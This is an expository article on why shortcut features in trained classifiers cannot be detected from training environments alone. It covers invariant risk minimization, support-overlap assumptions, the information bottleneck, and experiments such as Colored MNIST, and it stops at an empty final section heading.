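# Undetectability of shortcut features from training environments alone

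## Shortcut features, training environments and what counts as detection

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories after training on labelled examples. It often comes to depend on a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but may relate to the label differently elsewhere. For example, grass predicts the label "cow" when most training photographs of cows show them on grass, but it doesn't help identify a cow on a beach. A classifier that uses a shortcut feature can perform exactly as well as the ideal classifier, which ignores it, in every setting that supplied training data. Whether more data could distinguish the two depends on how the features vary between settings and where the classifier will be used later, both of which must be assumed because the training data cannot establish them.

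*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy experiment in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were in the other two corners. At least three rules therefore solve the task, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels. All three also do well on new pictures made the same way, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule the network learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters varied the positions.

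### Cows, camels and environments

The field's standard example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can keep its training error low by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then misclassifies cows on a sandy beach.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) provides the evidence for this. It reports the results of running three photographs through a commercial tagging service. The service labelled a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for the other two photographs, which showed cows by the sea. Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but the paper also tests a classifier trained on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Its error was 19.06%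 at the camera sites used in training and 41.04% at new sites in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new sites was still more than double, so the surrounding scenery cannot be the whole cause.

Each camera site is an environment, meaning a setting that produces data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. In the cow example, Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one environment where 80% of the cows stand on grass and another, perhaps a different country, where 90% do. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because it relates to the label in the same way in both environments, while grass is a shortcut feature because its relation to the label varies. This variation is the only clue to the difference, and people usually lose it by pooling and shuffling their data, after which they can't tell which correlations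 held steady across sources.

Write $R_e(f)$ for the risk of a classifier $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ the label, $P_e$ their joint distribution in environment $e$, and $\ell$ the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. The penalty may be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, or it may grow with the learner's confidence in a wrong answer. The learner has labelled data from $E$ training environments. The goal is a low worst-case risk, $\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R_e(f)$, where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains the training environments and every other environment under consideration.

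Whether a method can have any guarantee depends on which environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that if $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is unrestricted, then for any classifier a method produces, it includes an environment where every label is the opposite of the classifier's prediction and the error is 100%. Every guarantee therefore needs a restriction on $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, usually that invariant features keep their relation to the label while everything else may shift.

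Many results also restrict the support, the set of feature values that occur with positive probability or density. If the training photographs show only grass and sand, support overlap means that new environments also show only grass and sand, though perhaps in very different proportions. A country where 5% of cows stand on grass and the rest on sand meets this condition, but a snowfield does not. Overlap can hold for each feature separately but fail for the pair. If every training cow stood on grass and every training camel on sand, a cow on sand would combine two familiar values in a way that never occurred in training. Ahuja and colleagues therefore list overlap of the joint support as a separate assumption.

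Papers on shortcut learning use their terms inconsistently. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, say that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut, and they list three competing definitions, based on distribution shift, causation and robustness to small perturbations. Many papers use "spurious", which in statistics means correlated without being causal, but a correlation can be spurious in this sense without being unstable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night. Changing the tide would not change the light, because the phase of the moon explains both, yet the correlation is probably stable and could be useful for prediction. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid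 "spurious" for a related reason and use "environmental" instead.

Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that someone sorting birds by habitat needs the background, and the bird's own features become the distraction. The formal definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires that a shortcut carry information about the target during training that the core feature lacks, and none in deployment. This is too narrow to cover the cow example. If shape already determines the label, grass adds no information even in training, but a classifier can still depend on grass.

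### Ordinary training and the search for invariance

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss on the training data. With equal weight on each environment, it solves

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}R_e(f)$$

In practice, the risks are averages over finite samples. Theorists mostly assume unlimited data from each training environment to rule out small samples as the cause of a failure.

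Nothing in the formula favours a stable feature over an unstable one. Arjovsky and colleagues showed the consequence with Colored MNIST, which they built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, flipped a random 25% of the labels, and coloured each image red or green. Colour does not match the final label in 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. A network trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

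The same paper introduced invariant risk minimization (IRM), which seeks a representation of the input on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment at once. In its constrained form it reads

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e=1}^{E}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the input into a representation, for instance a description of the animal without the background, and the classifier $w$ turns the representation into a prediction. The composition $w\circ\Phi$ applies $\Phi$ and then $w$, and $\bar w$ ranges over all possible choices of $w$. The sum is again the ERM objective, up to a constant factor. The constraint is the invariance test, which requires the best classifier on the representation to be the same in every training environment.

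For the usual graded losses, $\Phi$ passes the test exactly when, for every value $h$, the expected label given $\Phi(X)=h$ is the same in all environments where $h$ occurs. This condition does not constrain values that occur in only one environment.

Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. A grassy photograph then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. The best probability estimate therefore differs between environments, so a representation that uses only grass fails the test. It would pass if the test counted only classification errors, because "grass means cow" is the best rule in both environments.

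The constraint puts one optimization inside another, which is hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a penalized form, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e=1}^{E}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

$\Phi$ now outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier that stays at 1. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how fast the risk in environment $e$ would change if all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when no small rescaling would help. The number $\lambda\geq 0$ sets how heavily a nonzero gradient is penalized. The penalty covers only rescalings, while the constraint covers every possible $\bar w$, so the penalized form can accept predictors that the constrained form would exclude. The penalized form worked fairly well on Colored MNIST, with 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in the test environment.

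The target is the optimal invariant predictor, the best classifier that uses all the invariant features and no shortcut feature. The Bayes classifier, by contrast, has the lowest possible risk on a given distribution because it uses every informative feature, including shortcuts. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) makes this difference easy to compute by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour. Both bits and the label take the values +1 or −1.

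The best predictor on the pooled training data outputs about 0.89 when both bits are +1. When the digit bit is +1 and the colour bit is −1, it outputs about −0.31, so its sign follows the colour bit. The optimal invariant predictor outputs 0.5 or −0.5 according to the digit bit alone. In the environment where colour's correlation with the label is reversed, the colour-led predictor gives the wrong sign 90% of the time, and its loss (half the squared error) is 0.985. The optimal invariant predictor's loss is 0.375, the same as in training, and a predictor that always outputs zero would have a loss of 0.5.

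Rosenfeld and colleagues give the general definition in a model with bell-shaped feature distributions. The label $y$ is +1 with probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise. The invariant features $z_c$ scatter around $y\mu_c$ with variance $\sigma_c^2$, and the shortcut features $z_e$ scatter around $y\mu_e$ with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The optimal invariant predictor computes the log-odds of the label from the invariant features only:

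$$\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}+\frac{2\mu_c}{\sigma_c^2}\cdot z_c$$

The Bayes classifier for environment $e$ adds the term $(2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2)\cdot z_e$. Because $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ change with the environment, a coefficient fitted to the training environments can have the wrong sign in a new one.

Whether the two classifiers differ in training depends on how much information the invariant features carry about the label. Ahuja and colleagues call these features fully informative when the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once they are known. They argue that most human-labelled datasets are of this kind, since a person who labels a photograph "cow" does so by looking at the cow. The optimal invariant predictor then has the lowest achievable risk, which a shortcut classifier can at best match. In Colored MNIST, the invariant feature is only partially informative because of the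 flipped labels. The shortcut classifier therefore does better in training than the ideal one, and selecting by training score favours the shortcut.

### Existence, selection and detection

People discussing shortcuts tend to conflate three questions: whether a shortcut classifier exists that matches the ideal one in every training environment, whether training produces it, and whether an observer could tell if training had produced it.

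Most of the theorems exhibit a classifier with the stated property, which proves that one exists but not that any training procedure would produce it.

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) shows that whether training selects a shortcut is a separate question from whether the data contain one and whether the classifier eventually fails. In the model, an invariant bit agrees with the label with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$, and a shortcut bit agrees with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ varies by environment. The learner is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. If the invariant bit is perfect ($\gamma=1$) and the shortcut agrees with the label more often than not, though not always, training gives the shortcut some weight, but always less than the invariant bit, so the classifier makes no errors in any environment. If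 the invariant bit is noisy, the classifier switches to following the shortcut once the average training $\rho$ exceeds $\gamma$.

Even then, the shortcut rule's error depends on the environment where the classifier is used. With $\gamma=0.55$ and an average training $\rho$ of 0.80, the formulas give the shortcut rule an error of 15% in a new environment with $\rho=0.70$ and 65% in one with $\rho=-0.30$. The invariant rule's error is 22.5% in both.

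Which feature a network learns also depends on the network itself. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In their experiments, networks could rely on a less predictive feature if it was available enough, while linear models showed relatively little of this bias. Theory has not settled how the training algorithm affects the outcome. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts a network in small steps using random portions of the data. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that under this method a shortcut comes to dominate in a two-layer network when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. Li and colleagues find that the same method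 favours the core feature, while gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut. Their analysis assumes that separate subnetworks for the two features have already formed, so the results need not conflict, but neither establishes a general rule.

Whether a shortcut feature can be detected depends on what information the observer has. The first case is an observer who has only the scores, one per training environment. If the scores tie, this observer has no basis for detecting a shortcut. If they differ, outside knowledge can help. For example, an observer who knows that the flipped labels in Colored MNIST limit a shape-based rule to about 75% accuracy can infer that a classifier with 87.4% accuracy uses more than the digit's shape.

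An observer who also has the individual predictions on training inputs can learn more than the scores alone show. Two classifiers with equal error rates may err on different photographs, and the most informative photographs are those where the features disagree, such as the minority of cows that stand on sand. If the training data contains no such photographs, or if the observer does not suspect the background, the predictions are little more useful than the scores.

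The best-placed observer can query the classifier on new inputs or inspect its internals. Hermann and colleagues queried each trained network on 900 inputs, arranged in a grid over all combinations of the two features, and compared its decisions with those of the best possible classifier. They could make this grid because they had built the data and knew what the two features were, which is seldom true of someone working with a collection of photographs.

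How much each observer can find also depends on which inputs the shortcut affects. Some classifiers, such as the colour-led classifier on Colored MNIST, use the shortcut on training inputs and so differ from the optimal invariant predictor on some of them. Others agree with the optimal invariant predictor on all or nearly all training inputs, and the shortcut changes their predictions only on inputs that were absent or very rare in training.

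In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the training data doesn't reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut. The invariant feature $x_{\text{inv}}$ and the shortcut $x_{\text{sh}}$ are each 0 or 1 in training, and the label equals $x_{\text{inv}}$. A classifier that outputs 1 when $x_{\text{inv}}+\tfrac12 x_{\text{sh}}-\tfrac34$ is positive is right on all four combinations, as is a classifier that ignores the shortcut. But in an environment where $x_{\text{sh}}=2$ and $x_{\text{inv}}=0$, the sum is 0.25, so the first classifier outputs 1 when the label is 0.

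Both kinds occur in the proofs. For cases with few training environments, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct predictors that achieve a lower risk than the ideal predictor by using shortcut features on ordinary training inputs. Their other main construction departs from the ideal predictor only on rare inputs, and the classifiers in the theorems of Ahuja and colleagues can agree with it on the whole training support.

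This division is based on behaviour, not mechanism. Suppose again that every training cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, and that a network detects only grass. Its predictions on the training photographs match the ideal classifier's, so its reliance on grass counts as hidden, even though it classifies every picture by whether it contains grass. Someone who could read the network's internals might notice this on the first photograph, but someone who had only its outputs would need a picture that breaks the pattern, such as a cow on sand.

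## Proofs from feature support: classifiers that agree on every training input

In the reversed-label argument, every prediction is wrong in a new environment because the labels have changed meaning, so that an animal labelled a cow in training is now labelled a camel. The usual response is to fix the labelling rule for all environments and let only the inputs vary.

Fixing the rule doesn't guarantee that a learner can identify it, even from a short list of candidates. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that knows the correct rule is one of three, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to infinitely many inputs. With three rules and two labels, at least two rules agree on any given input, so some pair of rules agrees on infinitely many inputs. If a million training examples all come from those inputs, they fit both rules equally well. The learner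 then gives the same answer whichever of the two is correct, so it is wrong in at least one case. An adversary picks the training inputs in this proof, so it doesn't predict how ordinary datasets behave. But it means every guarantee needs an assumption about how the training inputs relate to later ones, even when there are few possible rules. Consistent with this, *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) reports negative results for unrestricted environments and positive results for environments that share enough structure, provided the learner sees enough of them.

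The assumption that matters most in the proofs below is support overlap.

### Four training inputs and infinitely many perfect rules

The last section's example of a hidden shortcut comes from a two-bit model that Ahuja and colleagues use to introduce their theorems. The invariant bit $x_{\text{inv}}$ is a fair coin flip and the label equals it. The shortcut bit $x_{\text{sh}}$ copies the invariant bit with probability $p_e>\tfrac12$, which depends on the environment. Consider all the rules that output 1 when

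$$w_{\text{inv}}x_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{sh}}x_{\text{sh}}-\tfrac12(w_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{sh}})\ \geq\ 0$$

and 0 otherwise. The left side is the rule's score. When the two bits agree, the score is $\tfrac12(w_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{sh}})$ for label 1 and minus that for label 0. When they disagree, it is $\tfrac12(w_{\text{inv}}-w_{\text{sh}})$ for label 1 and minus that for label 0. Every rule with $w_{\text{inv}}>|w_{\text{sh}}|$ therefore classifies all four inputs correctly.

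The earlier example has weights 1 and 0.5. Its training scores are −0.75 and −0.25 for label 0, and 0.25 and 0.75 for label 1. At $x_{\text{inv}}=0$ and $x_{\text{sh}}=5$ the score is 1.75, so the rule outputs 1, although the label is 0.

Adding training environments, even infinitely many, doesn't break the tie. Environments in this model differ only in how often each of the four inputs occurs, and a rule that is right on all four has zero error whatever the frequencies. The invariance test doesn't break the tie either. Given both bits, the expected label is $x_{\text{inv}}$ in every environment, so a representation that keeps both bits passes. The test could work in Colored MNIST because the flipped labels left colour with extra information about the label, and the amount varied between environments.

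Whether the rule makes errors depends on the range of the shortcut. With weights 1 and 0.5, the rule is right for every $x_{\text{sh}}$ from −0.5 up to, but not including, 1.5. If the shortcut stays in $\{0,1\}$, the rule makes no errors, even in an environment where the shortcut bit is always the opposite of the label. A smaller shortcut weight widens the safe range but doesn't remove the limit. At $w_{\text{sh}}=0.01$, the rule first fails at $x_{\text{sh}}=50.5$. The rule therefore fails only on backgrounds more extreme than any in training, not on a familiar background behind the wrong animal.

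### Invariant features outside their training range

The general theorems use a model in which each input has several invariant features $z_{\text{inv}}$ and several shortcut features $z_{\text{sh}}$:

$$y=\mathbb{1}[w^*\cdot z_{\text{inv}}\geq 0]\oplus n,\qquad x=S(z_{\text{inv}},z_{\text{sh}})$$

The label depends on which side of a flat boundary the invariant features lie on. The noise $n$ then flips the label (written $\oplus$) with probability $q<\tfrac12$, independently of all the features. The learner sees only $x$, an invertible linear mixture of the features. The invariant features are fully informative, and the lowest achievable error is $q$.

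Theorem 2 of Ahuja and colleagues assumes that the invariant features in training are bounded and strictly separable, meaning that they stay within a finite distance of the origin and a gap separates them from the boundary on both sides. New environments may place the features anywhere. Under these conditions, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of $q$ in every environment.

The proof works by tilting the boundary slightly. Suppose $z_{\text{inv}}$ consists of two measurements of an animal's shape and the true weights are $(1,0)$. Suppose also that every training point lies at least 0.5 from the boundary and at most 2 from the origin. Changing the weights to $(1,\,0.125)$ changes each training score by at most 0.25, so every point stays on the same side. Both boundaries, and infinitely many between them, produce the same training data. The two boundaries give different labels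 to $(0.1,-1)$, which lies in the gap between the training classes, and to $(1,-10)$, which lies far outside the training range. If an algorithm returns one boundary and the other is true, its error is $1-q$ in an environment that consists entirely of one such point. Choosing at random among the candidates would hardly help, since there are infinitely many.

The proof does not involve the shortcut, so a learner that knew which features were invariant and used only those would face the same impossibility. The proof also uses an extreme environment. In the numerical example, the two boundaries differ by about 7 degrees, so a new environment with more evenly spread inputs would raise the error only slightly. The proof needs at least two invariant features, because with only one, a boundary through the origin cannot tilt, but it extends to more than two classes and to partially informative invariant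 features.

### Shortcut features inside and outside their training range

Theorem 3 is about what happens to the shortcut when the invariant features stay within their training support. Both halves of the theorem assume that the training features are bounded and that the invariant ones are strictly separable.

In the first half, every combination of feature values in a new environment also lies within the training support, so ERM and IRM both succeed. A classifier with the minimum error $q$ in training must agree with the ideal classifier on all training inputs, apart from a set of probability zero. New environments contain no other inputs, so it agrees with the ideal classifier there too. Some of these classifiers give weight to the shortcut without losing accuracy.

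In the second half, the shortcut may take new values, and ERM and IRM both fail. The proof adds a weight on the shortcut to the ideal classifier, small enough that bounded shortcut values cannot push any training point across the gap. The resulting classifier still has error $q$ in every training environment, so it solves the ERM problem and satisfies the IRM constraint, but a large enough increase in the shortcut feature flips its prediction. ERM and IRM fail here only in the sense that bad classifiers satisfy both objectives as well as good ones do. The proof does not establish which of the tied classifiers a training run will find.

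The overlap in the first half must hold for the two features jointly. If every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand ($p_e=1$ in the two-bit model), a rule that uses only the background has zero training error but misclassifies every cow on sand. Overlap in each feature separately protects the proof's classifiers with a small shortcut weight, but not every classifier that ties with them in training.

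IRM can be even weaker than the theorem suggests because, as *DivIL* (2025) explains, the invariance condition applies only where the supports of the environments intersect. If each camera site has its own background and the representation records it, the supports do not intersect, and the representation satisfies the condition trivially.

Nonlinear classifiers can fail worse, even without extreme values. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the example of cat and dog photographs whose top-left pixel is always red in training. A network could learn "cat or dog, but swap the answer if that pixel isn't red". It would classify every training photograph correctly and every test photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow incorrectly. The error on those test photographs is 100%, as in the reversed-label argument, but here the labelling rule is the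 same in training and test.

The main theorem also narrows the overlap condition. Suppose the true rule uses at most $k$ of $n$ features and the learner considers only rules that do the same. Given roughly $(d+k\log n)/\epsilon$ training examples, where $d$ measures how flexible the rules are, every rule that fits the training data very probably has an error of at most $\epsilon$ in certain new environments. These are the environments where the features used by that rule or the true rule have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features may change in any way, including the background if neither rule uses it.

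A second version of the theorem replaces equal distributions with approximate overlap. If every event defined on those same features with probability at least $\epsilon$ in the new environment is at least $r$ times as probable in training, the required number of examples grows by a factor of about $1/r$, or about 100 when $r=0.01$. Overlap in the strict sense therefore gives only a weak guarantee when the values that matter are rare in training.

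In other recent work, Yang and colleagues treat overlap as a yes-or-no requirement. They prove that if training can sample every possible input, a finite list of candidate rules is learnable whatever the test distribution. If some inputs can never occur in training, learning can fail even with many different training inputs, because the missing ones may be those on which the rules differ. For any list of three or more rules, there is a training distribution over infinitely many inputs for which every learner exceeds some fixed error at least half the time on at least one of the rules.

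*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) goes further and describes overlapping support as a necessary condition for transfer to a new environment. This is too strong as a general claim. The paper argues that without overlap, a standard upper bound on error in the new environment exceeds 100%, but a bound that high doesn't show that the error itself is high. The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues holds even when features that neither rule uses have no overlap, and linear regression can transfer without overlap even on the features that matter.

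### Why linear regression can extrapolate

Arjovsky and colleagues analysed linear regression, where the label is a number given by $y=w^*\cdot z_{\text{inv}}+\varepsilon$ with noise $\varepsilon$, and both kinds of feature may take any value in new environments. They proved that IRM recovers $w^*$ if the training environments are varied enough and there are more than twice as many of them as input dimensions. Ahuja and colleagues add that this remains true when all the training data come from a bounded region, so the result doesn't rely on hidden support overlap.

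The difference comes from how much information each label provides. If $y=2x$, measurements between 0 and 1 determine the slope, and therefore the value at $x=100$. If the label records only whether $x$ exceeds a threshold, and no training value falls between 0.4 and 0.6, any threshold in that gap fits the data.

The two-bit example shows the same thing. If its labels are treated as the numbers 0 and 1, the ideal predictor is the only function of the form $a\,x_{\text{inv}}+b\,x_{\text{sh}}+c$ that reproduces them exactly. The input (0, 0) forces $c=0$, then (0, 1) forces $b=0$, and (1, 0) forces $a=1$. A score of 0.25 classifies an input with label 1 correctly, but as a numerical prediction it is off by 0.75.

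In regression, a shortcut can still carry information that the invariant features lack, and ERM then uses it. Suppose $y=x_{\text{inv}}+\varepsilon$ and $x_{\text{sh}}=y+\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is noise with variance 1. If $x_{\text{inv}}$ and $\varepsilon$ both have variance 1, the best predictor gives each feature a weight of ½. If both have variance 2, the best weights are ⅓ on the invariant feature and ⅔ on the shortcut. Because the weights change between environments, the invariance test can detect the shortcut. If a predictor keeps the shortcut, its squared error grows without bound as $x_{\text{sh}}$ does.

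All of this assumes that the relation is also linear outside the training range. If the true curve bent at $x=2$, data between 0 and 1 would not reveal it. Recent results on extrapolation replace linearity with other, comparably strong assumptions. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives convergence rates beyond the training support for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in a small region determine them everywhere. Its estimators also need an estimate of the test distribution's support, which the training data do not provide. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) relies on noise that enters before the function is applied. The advantage of regression is therefore that numerical labels, combined with a strong assumption about the function's shape, can determine its values outside the training range. In classification, linear boundaries at different angles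 can fit the same training labels, even when the true boundary is assumed to be exactly linear.

### The information bottleneck as a remedy

Ahuja and colleagues propose to choose among the tied classifiers with the information bottleneck, a principle that favours representations which keep as little information about the input as the task allows. They measure that information by entropy, which is higher the more spread out and unpredictable a quantity is. Their method solves

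$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \sum_{e=1}^{E}h_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\leq r,\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $h_e$ is the entropy of the predictor's score in environment $e$, and $r$ is the highest average risk the method allows. The last condition is the invariance test. The method is called IB-IRM with this condition and IB-ERM without it.

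In the two-bit example with $p_e=0.9$, the lowest-entropy representation that allows zero error keeps only the invariant bit and has an entropy of 1 bit. Keeping both bits also allows zero error but raises the entropy to about 1.47 bits. Keeping only the shortcut bit gives an entropy of 1 bit, but with 10% error.

Theorem 4 extends this to the general model. It requires invariant features that are bounded, strictly separable and within their training support, and it places no restriction on the shortcut's values in new environments. It does restrict how the shortcut arises in training, where it must be a linear function of the invariant features plus independent, bounded noise $W$ with mean zero:

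$$z_{\text{sh}}=A\,z_{\text{inv}}+W$$

Any score that uses the shortcut then splits into a part that depends on $z_{\text{inv}}$ and a part that depends only on $W$. The full score is on the correct side for every value of $W$, including those that push it towards the wrong side, so the first part must be on the correct side by itself. Deleting the second part leaves the error unchanged. It also lowers the entropy, because adding independent noise to a quantity always raises its entropy. The solution with the lowest entropy gives the shortcut no weight, so IB-ERM and IB-IRM succeed where ERM and IRM do not.

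The bottleneck can also select the wrong feature. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label is 1 when two fair invariant bits differ and 0 otherwise, except for random flips at rate $q$. A shortcut bit copies the label with an error rate that varies between environments but stays below $q$. The bottleneck alone selects the shortcut because it is more accurate in training and requires keeping less information. The invariance test rejects the shortcut because its reliability varies, which is the reason to combine the test with the bottleneck.

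The table below lists the methods with a guarantee in each case. "Full" means that the invariant features are fully informative, and "partial" means that they are partially informative. Each guarantee has further conditions, such as separability or enough environments.

| Task | Invariant features | Do they stay in their training support? | Does the shortcut? | Methods with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
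| Linear classification | Full or partial | No | Yes or no | None |
| Linear classification | Full | Yes | No | IB-ERM, IB-IRM |
| Linear classification | Partial | Yes | No | IB-IRM |
| Linear classification | Full | Yes | Yes | ERM, IRM, IB-ERM, IB-IRM |
| Linear classification | Partial | Yes | Yes | IRM, IB-IRM |
| Linear regression | Full | No | No | ERM, IRM, IB-ERM, IB-IRM |
| Linear regression | Partial | No | No | IRM, IB-IRM |

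Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM as the default because people rarely know whether their invariant features are fully informative, and IB-IRM is the only method that appears in every row where success is possible.

Their experiments only partly support this advice. Because entropy is hard to optimize, they penalize the variance of the score, which limits how large the entropy can be. In the two-bit example, the same penalty speeds up training towards the ideal rule. They ran the four methods on the linear unit tests, a set of small synthetic problems. The cow-and-camel problem has fully informative invariant features, but the numbers that describe the animal are a hundred times smaller than those that describe the background. The other two problems have partially informative invariant features.

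| Problem and measure | Training environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels, error rate | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Cows and camels, error rate | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Second classification problem, error rate | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Second classification problem, error rate | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Regression, mean squared error | 3 | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 |

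IB-ERM nearly solves the cow-and-camel problem. IB-IRM solves it with three environments but does little better than guessing with six, although the theory covers both cases. On the second classification problem, no method works with three environments. With six, the two methods that include the invariance test do best.

The results on images are harder to connect to the theorems. One dataset gives each of the ten MNIST digits its own colour, which appears on every image of that digit in one training environment and on at least 90% in the other. In the test environment the colours are random. ERM reached 60.3% accuracy and IB-ERM 71.8%, while a model trained on randomly coloured digits reached 99.0%. But a tenth of the second training environment, about 2,000 images, had random colours, so every pairing of digit and colour occurred in training. Joint overlap therefore holds at the level of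 digit and colour, and a classifier that used only colour would make training errors that a correct classifier would not. ERM's poor result must then come from limited data or from the training process, and the bottleneck improved accuracy for a reason other than the one in Theorem 4.

A closer match is a set of object photographs from COCO whose test backgrounds have colours absent from training. On these, IB-ERM raised accuracy from 22.7% to 31.7%, and IB-IRM reached 25.1%. On the wildlife-camera photographs, IB-ERM raised accuracy from 49.8% to 56.4%, but there were only three runs, and ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

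On the original Colored MNIST, IRM and IB-IRM both reached about 67% accuracy when Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty strengths using labelled data from the test environment. When they chose them using only the training environments, all four methods scored below 20%. The successful runs therefore depended on information that was not in the training environments.

### Detecting a shortcut or preferring a simpler rule

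The bottleneck picks the ideal classifier in the two-bit example, but without any evidence that the shortcut is unstable. The training data, including the frequencies, would be identical in a second world where the label depends on both bits through the rule with weights 1 and 0.5. The bottleneck would again keep only $x_{\text{inv}}$, because it chooses the simpler of two representations that fit the training data equally well. It would then misclassify the input $x_{\text{inv}}=0$, $x_{\text{sh}}=5$, whose label in the second world is 1. Theorem 4's assumptions make the simpler choice correct by excluding this world, since both features would be invariant there and the value 5 would lie outside their support.

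Yang and colleagues separate these two kinds of success with an example. The candidate rules are "always 0" and, for each whole number $i$, "1 at $i$ and 0 everywhere else". A learner sees the labels of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and always returns the first rule on its list that fits them. If "always 0" is true and comes first on the list, the learner is right from the start, but infinitely many other rules still fit after any finite number of labels. The learner is right because of the order of its list, and nothing it has observed could convince someone who had ordered the list differently.

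The bottleneck does not distinguish between the shortcut bit and the invariant bit when they agree on every training input. If $p_e=1$, then the shortcut bit, the invariant bit and the pair all have an entropy of 1 bit and allow zero error. Theorem 4 avoids this case by requiring the shortcut to contain its own noise. Choosing the simplest rule can also select an unintended one. In the toy experiment with stars and moons, counting white pixels was arguably the simplest of the three rules that solved the task, but few people would call it the intended rule.

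Aaronson and colleagues defend a related preference, for rules that use few features, but acknowledge a problem that they trace to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green until some future date and blue afterwards, so every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. A rule for "grue" needs time as an extra feature if the learner starts with "green" and "blue". But Goodman argued that "green" would be the more complicated word for people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen". A preference for few features therefore assumes that the learner already has the right list of features.

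That is a limitation when the learner sees only mixtures of the underlying features. Ahuja and colleagues point out that a penalty on the number of input variables cannot replace the bottleneck in their model, because a rule that uses one underlying feature may need every observed variable. Aaronson and colleagues address this difficulty by extending their theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, regardless of which variables those directions combine. The true and learned rules must still meet the overlap condition along the directions they use.

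They also tried the preference on census data, training models on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and testing them on Texans. A penalty controlled how many of 711 columns each model used. With about 102 columns, balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes) was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 702 columns, it was 87.6% on Californians and 77.3% on Texans. Someone with only Californian data would have seen almost no difference between the two models and had a slight reason to choose the worse one. The sparser models also tended to use columns whose distributions differed less between the states, which fits the theorem. Aaronson and colleagues treat this as an association because they compared the columns one at a time, while the theorem concerns the joint distribution of the columns and includes those used by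 the unknown true rule.

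## Proof from high dimension: a classifier that departs from the ideal only on rare inputs

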